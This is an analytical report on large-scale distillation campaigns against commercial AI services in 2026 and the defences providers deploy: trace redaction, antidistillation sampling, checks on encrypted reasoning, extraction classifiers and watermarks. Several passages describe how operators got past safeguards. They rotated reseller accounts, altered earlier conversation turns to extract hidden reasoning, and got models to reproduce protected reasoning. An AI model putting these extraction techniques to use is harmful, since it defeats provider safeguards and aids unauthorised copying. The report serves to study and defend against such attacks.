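Weak agents already struggle to choose the right skills from a handful. When Zhu and colleagues added five irrelevant skills to the relevant ones, Qwen3.5-9B's score for choosing the right skills fell from 92% to 44%, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 100% to 90%. Han and colleagues found that going from one installed skill to ten caused a clear drop, especially for weaker models, and that in most of the failures the agent opened no skill. A separate program could choose the skill for the agent, but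 only if the task matched one of the copied families.

Even the victims' scores on the chosen task families are a poor measure of their general ability. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75.82% of the tasks in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. On the wider range of work in *SkillForgeBench*, it did best of the eight agents tested but met every requirement for the finished work on only 40.9% of tasks.

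## Large-scale campaigns against commercial services

The experiments described so far copied one skill, one tool or one kind of task at a time. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese AI developers of copying on a much larger scale. In the largest reported case, one company had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. Much of the reported traffic involved tool use and agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands itself.

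The accusers claim that the developers sent the queries, that they trained models on the replies, and that this training explains why their models are good at using tools. Each claim needs different evidence. A provider can find the queries in its own logs, but it can't normally see a rival's training runs. Even a full list of the training data wouldn't show how well the model would have used tools without the replies.

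### What the accusers reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs got access through resellers, which run large pools of accounts and replace the ones that Anthropic bans. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

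MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted agentic coding, tool use and orchestration (coordinating tools and agents on a larger job). When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also targeted tool use, along with coding, data analysis and controlling a computer's screen and keyboard.

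OpenAI and Google made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare reported.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them.

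| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning on agentic tasks, software engineering and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering Kimi customers and collecting reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Answering some users of coding agents and collecting reasoning |
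| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning up collected reasoning, and writing and testing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Repeating its own users' coding sessions with Claude |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. The other two labs were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought recorded exchanges from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. A lab can therefore acquire traces without sending any queries itself.

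It is hard to tell how much training data these totals represent, partly because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts an exchange. An agent that makes 50 sequential calls to tools the customer runs may need about 50 exchanges for a single task. If every exchange came from runs of that length, Alibaba's 151 million would cover about three million tasks.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that targeted hidden reasoning, which can make traces more useful for training. The operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form without breaking the company's encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI found 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign,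 there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said DeepSeek and StepFun had copied abilities that included agentic functions. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but the advisory's summary doesn't accuse it of directing them.

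### Answers to imitate and tasks to practise on

In its February account, Anthropic described two uses for the harvested replies. A lab can train its model directly on Claude's answers, or it can have Claude produce tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says that Alibaba trained its Qwen models on Claude's answers, which is the imitation described earlier. It says Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, saved the results and converted them into fine-tuning data.

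The second use needs far fewer replies from Claude. Suppose a lab has Claude write 20,000 programming tasks, with the files they need and tests that check the solutions, and has its own model practise on them. At eight attempts per task, the model makes 160,000 attempts in one pass without querying Claude. The model can also develop its own way of working, so its tool calls may not look much like Claude's.

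Several of the September cases fit this description. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solve them and build tests, and Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments. Xiaomi had Claude rebuild developers' working environments from records of their coding sessions.

The labs' own customers may have been another source of tasks. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges. DeepSeek reportedly did the same to some customers who used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode. These requests contain real problems, often with related code and tool results. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, considers such material scarce and says in *How distillation is used today and what performance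 uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set.

Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against written criteria, which could provide rewards when no program can check a result. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had done this during a live training run, because its access was spread over many accounts. He gave this view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to the February accusations.

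### Evidence that the labs sent the queries

The evidence for the queries comes mainly from the providers' records. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. It said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans.

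This is fairly strong evidence if Anthropic has described it accurately, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for linking the campaign against it to Moonshot and declined to provide more information, for security reasons. The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and used the February campaigns to argue for them.

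How much of the traffic came from each lab is less certain than the total. Resellers mix many customers' requests, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some of the traffic may also not have been for training. Moonshot passed on requests from its own customers, and may have wanted many of the answers simply to serve them. If it had done this at the reported rate for the whole of May, June and July, those requests would have come to about 2.8 million, or 12% of Moonshot's total.

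China's government rejects the accusations. In July it said that the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the agencies' advisory in September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The article also said that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment.

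### Evidence that they trained on the replies

Anthropic can't normally see what happens to a reply after it leaves the company's servers. Yet it states without qualification that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training.

Anthropic may have learned some of this from the labs' requests to Claude, since someone who asks Claude to fix a training program may have to show it the program and describe the data. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write the software for distilling Claude, and then to start and monitor training runs. Alibaba also used Claude to build infrastructure for developing models. Anthropic doesn't say whether it learned what went into Qwen this way.

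Another clue is that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, because a model trained to predict those outputs also learns phrases that are common in them. But a model could also have learned the name from conversations posted online, and the clue doesn't show how many Claude outputs a lab used.

The agencies are more specific about which models were trained on which, but at least one of their lists can't be entirely right. They say DeepSeek used data from a dozen US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so neither model can have helped train it, though they could have contributed to later versions of V3.

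The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI later said that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

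Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Lambert also thinks, based on the dates, that Fable probably had no effect on K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

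Fifteen days would be far too short to develop K3, but might be enough to add some of Fable's answers to a last round of fine-tuning. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within a day. But Anthropic's September account gives this possibility little support. Anthropic says there that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu eventually abandoned. It describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mainly at Claude Opus.

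Claude Opus is therefore a more plausible teacher for K3 than Fable. Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February, and some of the 23 million from May to July must have come before K3's release. Xia's point about the dates doesn't apply to these earlier exchanges. But they show only that Moonshot had the opportunity, and Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi models the exchanges helped to train.

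### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how much the labs wanted the data but don't measure how much it helped. In the experiment that used Kimi K3 as a teacher for web search, more than tripling the number of traces barely raised the student's score. A general agent needs more varied examples than a search agent, so it may keep improving for longer as data is added, but its improvement won't be proportional to the number of exchanges.

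In February, Anthropic said that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In September, it added that its own research had found "significant uplift" in areas such as tool use and coding, with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. This research shows what Anthropic could do with such data, but the labs may have used the data differently. Anthropic's account gives no scores for the research.

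The White House's earlier position was more modest. In an April memo, Kratsios wrote that foreign copies could not reproduce the full abilities of US models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The copies only "appear to match" US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Even Just Security, which calls for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model.

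In Interconnects, Lambert roughly estimated the size of the February harvest. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thought that much data could make a meaningful difference to a model, but he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the labs' success. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seemed negligible to him.

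The September figures weaken the part of this argument based on volume. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although the same text may appear many times when an agent resends a long conversation.

Lambert's main argument, which doesn't depend on volume, is that reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a model's final performance. The model has to generate the attempts itself, and this takes most of the computing power. Claude's answers can give it a good start, especially on a kind of work that is new to the lab, but much of the training remains. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits the earlier comparison of terminal agents.

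Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and argues that losing access to US models would not greatly hamper the Chinese labs. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without starting from examples of reasoning. This was less efficient and the model's output was somewhat odd, but it worked. The labs could also hire Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay experts to do. Beren thinks they copy models because it is cheaper.

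Beren says the hardest parts of reinforcement learning are building varied environments that a model can't cheat in and checking its results reliably, and that labs have to develop these abilities themselves. But Anthropic says the labs had Claude do this work, among other tasks. If so, Claude may have contributed to the reinforcement learning that Lambert and Beren present as the alternative to distillation. This matters less if another model could have done the work nearly as well. Lambert notes that many models can process training data, though one tends to be best.

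The labs' published methods don't settle the question either. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes using synthetic tools and simulated tasks to teach the model tool use. According to Lambert's summary of two later models, Kimi K2.5 was fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, and Zhipu's GLM-5 had separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work and general use.

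These methods credibly explain how the models learned to use tools, and they show that the labs did far more than copy answers. But some model had to write the synthetic tools and simulated tasks, and you can't tell from a list of stages whose answers the fine-tuning used. The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K2 on data from GPT-4o could be true even if Moonshot's description of its method is accurate.

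### A comparison that could separate the explanations

A lab could measure how much Claude's data contributes by training four versions of one model. All four would start from the same weights and use the same amount of compute.

| Version | Answers used for fine-tuning | Tasks used for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claude's | Written with Claude |
| B | From the lab's own or open models | Written with Claude |
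| C | Claude's | Written without Claude |
| D | From the lab's own or open models | Written without Claude |

The gap between A and B would show how much Claude's answers add when the tasks stay the same. The gap between A and C would show how much the tasks add, and the gap between A and D would show how much both add together. The choice of replacement data matters a great deal, because removing Claude's answers without replacing them would compare some data with none, whereas a lab that lost access to Claude would look for another source.

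The tests should come after reinforcement learning, because it can shrink the differences that imitation leaves. They should also include tools that none of the versions has seen. If D reached A's level after extra training, Claude would have saved the lab time and money without providing anything the lab couldn't develop itself. If D stayed behind however long it trained, the case that the lab depended on Claude would be much stronger.

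Only the accused labs have the exact data and training methods for this experiment, and either result could embarrass them. Anthropic and OpenAI could run something close to it with an open model and transcripts from their own services. They have already compared students trained on full reasoning with students trained on summaries, but both groups learned from the provider's model, so the comparison can't show how well a student would do without it. Finding a suitable starting model is also difficult. As Beren notes, reasoning traces are now all over the internet, so even a model never trained on stolen transcripts may have learned from Claude's or GPT's text.

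The model DeepSeek trained without starter examples is the closest model outsiders have to version D, but it was an experiment in reasoning and provides little evidence about how models learn to use tools. Researchers can also compare a finished model's tool calls with Claude's. A close match would suggest that the lab trained on Claude's traces, though it wouldn't show how well the model would have performed without them. Researchers would have to run the downloaded weights themselves, because if Anthropic is right about Moonshot and DeepSeek, some requests to their hosted services went to Claude, and a researcher using those services could be comparing Claude with itself.

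## What providers can withhold or change, and at what cost

Providers can make copying harder by removing details from traces, changing a model's output so that student models learn less from it, restricting access to the most useful material, or marking traces so that a model trained on them can be identified. All of these measures disadvantage honest customers, most often by giving them less information about what their agent did.

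### Removing details from the trace

A provider could return only the final answer, but customers would have no record of the work. *RedAct*, from June 2026, tries to remove only what a copier could reuse. A language model reads the hidden skill and lists the details worth protecting, such as formulas, thresholds and unusual choices of tool. The rewritten trace replaces those details with general descriptions but keeps the final output, the evidence of tool use and the order of events. In the security-alert example, a reader might still see that the agent measured port entropy and escalated the alert, but not the level that triggered the escalation.

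The researchers tested this on 75 long tasks from seven fields. Agents running on six commercial models reused the traces in three ways, and the table gives their average results. With no skill, the agents fully solved 45.2% of tasks and passed 68.0% of the individual checks. With the original skills, they solved 58.1% of tasks and passed 76.5% of checks.

| How the agents used the traces | Fully solved, full traces | Fully solved, redacted | Checks passed, full traces | Checks passed, redacted |
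|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent wrote skills from them | 53.9% | 46.1% | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| Several agents wrote and refined skills | 52.0% | 44.0% | 73.7% | 66.3% |
| Agents looked up similar traces as examples | 50.1% | 43.4% | 71.8% | 65.5% |

On individual checks, the full traces provided 45% to 67% of the original skills' benefit. With the redacted traces, agents did slightly worse than with no skill, perhaps because vague instructions misled them.

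Redaction gave less protection on the hardest tasks, where procedures matter most. On those tasks, skills that one agent wrote from full traces added 6.5 points to the checks passed, and skills from redacted traces still added 4.8. The gain in fully solved tasks shrank much more, from 6.3 points to 1.5, so the redacted traces seem to have helped agents get further without often helping them finish. Having more traces also helped. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.5% of tasks when it could consult eight redacted traces, compared with 49.8% without any. The researchers tried no more than eight, and a real copier may have thousands.

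The list of protected details was essential. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, traces rewritten without the list still gave a copier about half of the original skill's benefit on individual checks. Redaction therefore suits a company that wrote a skill and knows what is valuable in it. A provider of a general model has no such list for the millions of tasks its customers bring. Redaction also did less to stop CapaTheft, where the attackers already had the skills.

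The redacted traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of items such as final answers, tool names and required output fields, and lost about 71% of the protected details. But a customer who wants to know whether the agent's cutoff was sensible needs the number that the rewriting removes.

### Why customer-run tools limit redaction

A provider can redact only what the customer doesn't need. If the customer runs the calculator, the expression `4817 * 2936` has to arrive intact, or the calculator will return the wrong product. The provider has to send even valuable details when a tool needs them. For example, an agent can't search a customer's database for machines that contacted more than 100 ports unless the query includes the number 100.

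The provider could keep the number secret by having the database return all the traffic and applying the threshold on its own servers. The customer would then have to hand over far more data, which may be slow, expensive or against the customer's security rules. Customers run most of the tools that Claude calls, so making this change everywhere would affect many of them.

Providers can still check tool calls for leaked reasoning before returning them. According to O'Shei, OpenAI now does this by scanning the calls' arguments. This closes one route to the hidden reasoning, but customers still receive the ordinary calls, and a student model can learn from those.

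### Changing the words so that they teach less

Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, changes the teacher's output while the teacher is writing. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, describe how it uses a small stand-in for the student to work out a penalty for each possible next token. It adds this penalty to the teacher's scores, which changes the probabilities much as Allouah and colleagues' formula for the provider does, but one token at a time:

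new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λd)

Here λ sets the strength of the defence, and d is the token's estimated usefulness to the student, which is negative if the token would do harm. Suppose the teacher is about to choose the missing word in "The total is one day short, so I should ___ the dates", with λ = 1 and these invented values:

| Next word | Old probability | d | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
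| check | 60% | 2 | 10.4% |
| verify | 30% | 0 | 38.5% |
| compare | 9.99% | 0 | 12.8% |
| banana | 0.01% | −8 | 38.3% |

Moving probability from "check" to "verify" makes no difference to the reader. But a word that the teacher would almost never choose can become one of the most likely if it damages the student enough. A weaker setting reduces both this risk and the protection.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in practice: traces produced this way contained ungrammatical passages, nonsense words and endless repetition. Dao and colleagues saw the teacher switch languages in the middle of an English problem. Sometimes the final answer was correct although the reasoning had become meaningless, so a provider that checked only the answers would miss the damage. A copier can also easily recognise such traces and leave them out of the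 training set.

The answers can also become less accurate. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that antidistillation sampling lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's performance on the word problems in GSM8K by 37.9%, but also lowered the teacher's accuracy by 19.0%. DOGe, another method from 2025, retrains the teacher's final layer. It preserved the teacher's accuracy but lowered the student's performance by only 4.4%.

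The methods that followed in 2026 try to keep the text readable. Dao and colleagues leave the teacher's weights alone and train a small add-on that corrects its scores:

score = teacher's score + δ × correction

The provider can set δ from 0, which restores the original model, to 1. During training, the provider uses a stand-in student to find where imitation is easiest to disrupt, and the add-on shifts probability there among words that were already likely. The stand-in isn't needed after training, so the defence adds little computation to each answer. Dao and colleagues report that the teacher stays close to its original accuracy and fluency.

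Li and colleagues let the teacher model finish its response and then edit the reasoning. A small model reduces the reasoning to an outline, a program merges some of the steps, and the teacher rewrites the result in dense, formal prose that omits the intermediate derivations. The final answer stays the same. The text reads naturally but is meant to be hard for a student model to learn from, and the missing derivations also make the argument hard for a customer to follow.

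Hartman and colleagues delete whole sentences instead. They target "thought anchors", sentences that the model keeps referring back to as it reasons, and remove those that plan, express doubt or check earlier work before any that contain calculations. To see whether students pick up these anchors, they compared the five most influential sentences for a teacher and a student. On mathematics problems, the overlap rose modestly, from 0.33 before distillation to 0.41 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Students learned less from the shortened traces, but those traces also make the model's reasoning look more confident than it was.

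These experiments used mathematics and exam-style questions, and none tested tool calls. Tool calls would probably be harder to alter, because changing one digit of an expression or one letter of a file name can break them. A provider could more freely change the order of calls, the wording of searches and optional checks. Editing a run after it ends is also awkward when the agent uses the customer's tools, because the customer receives each call during the run. Changes to the reasoning may not hinder a copier who follows imitation with reinforcement learning, as the earlier tests of antidistillation sampling showed.

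Hartman and colleagues mention another approach that might affect honest customers less. The provider makes the same random choices for similar requests from different accounts, so a copier with thousands of accounts gets less variety, while a single customer notices nothing unusual.

### Restricting access to the reasoning

In October 2026, Anthropic said that, based on early evidence, its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. The defences protect Claude's hidden reasoning in three main ways.

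The first is a check on the encrypted reasoning that customers send back with each request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, explains that distillers had been altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the reasoning. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning haven't changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails or Claude continues without the reasoning, depending on the customer's settings. Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and now applies it to every account on its newest models. On several models, the reasoning also works only for the account that created it or for linked accounts. OpenAI has a similar check, according to O'Shei.

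Many honest developers edit conversations as well. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* lists common practices that now cause errors or lost reasoning, including updating the date in the system prompt, shortening old tool results and adding a tool partway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. Developers who drop the reasoning instead may pay for many more output tokens. A conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to a cheaper model also loses Fable's reasoning while the cheaper model is in use.

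The other measures target attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that classifiers block such attempts, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and that accounts with repeated attempts face tighter usage limits. Anthropic also charges for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

Agents make many requests, so even a low false-alarm rate per request can add up over a task. If a task takes 50 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 4.9% of tasks will have at least one. The real rate is lower than 0.1%, and false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most customers may never see one while a few see them often. Anthropic acknowledges that some legitimate requests are blocked and that customers still pay for them. In its February account of the campaigns,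 Anthropic had said it was developing safeguards that wouldn't degrade the service for legitimate customers.

Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It points out that distillers are paying customers, so a company that does nothing keeps the income from them and saves the cost of defences. Distillers can then move to whichever provider protects its models least.

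In Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure of 90% to 99% refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, not the quality of the resulting copies. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. A cut of that size to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million, far more than the few thousand traces that made a large difference in experiments with search agents. Copiers can also keep what they have already collected, or use summaries and let their models practise.

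OpenAI's main figure has a similar limitation. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but it does not measure what a student model can learn from the calls, results and summaries that customers still receive.

### Marking traces to recognise copies

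*RedAct* also tests watermarks in an agent's behaviour, which are meant to help a provider prove copying that it couldn't prevent. The provider adds a trigger phrase and a harmless action, such as a particular check of the computer's settings, to some of its traces. A student model trained on these traces may learn to take the action when the phrase appears. The provider can later give a suspected copy a task containing the phrase and see whether it takes the action.

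The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on watermarked traces and, for each watermark, ran each model 500 times on easy tasks. They measured false alarms on the same models before this training.

| Added habit | Detected, 8-billion-parameter student | Detected, 4-billion-parameter student | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action at the start or end | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0% |
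| Harmless check of the environment | 93.6% | 96.4% | 1.9% |
| Set phrase after an error | 28.3% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Repeated check after a tool result | 18.5% | 16.4% | 0% |

Even the weakest watermark could be useful if the provider can run the suspected model many times. At a detection rate of 18.5% per run, the chance of detecting it at least once in 20 independent runs is 98%.

Proving who did the copying would be harder. A model with the habit was probably trained on marked traces or text derived from them, but these could have come through a data vendor, as in the SenseTime case, or from conversations that customers posted online. The researchers describe watermarks as statistical evidence, not proof of ownership. They also tested students trained only to imitate the traces, and a habit that earns no reward might fade during reinforcement learning.

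Watermarks burden honest customers in ways that detection rates don't measure. *RedAct* inserts an action and its result into a finished trace, so the record includes a step the agent never took. A customer who runs the tool themselves would notice that the call never arrived. The agent could actually make the call, but then the customer would pay for a step that serves only the provider.

### What an auditor needs to see

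O'Shei argues that customers pay for the model's reasoning and need it to trace what happened in complex automated work, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A customer who sees the problem early may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive. Researchers also lose out when reasoning is hidden. Some prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Gemini's reasoning, which Google later stopped showing. Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation was the likely reason.

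How much secrecy interferes with an audit depends on what the customer wants to find out. A customer who runs the tools has its own log of every call, so it can establish without the provider's help which files an agent changed or which payments it requested. When the provider runs the tools, the customer has to trust the provider's record. In either case, it is hard to establish why an agent took an action if its reasoning is hidden. In the debugging run, for example, only the reasoning shows why the agent left the shared function alone, which both an auditor and a copier would want to know.

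Summarizing the model's reasoning is a compromise between showing and hiding it, but customers can't check the summary against the original. Hartman and colleagues note that summaries can introduce errors and obscure important steps. A provider could also show the full reasoning only to vetted customers, though they can still pass it on.

Customers can also audit a service by submitting their own test cases, such as two documents on either side of a suspected cutoff. SkillClone's attacker used the same kind of test to copy hidden rules, so a provider would find it hard to block that attack without also blocking audits.
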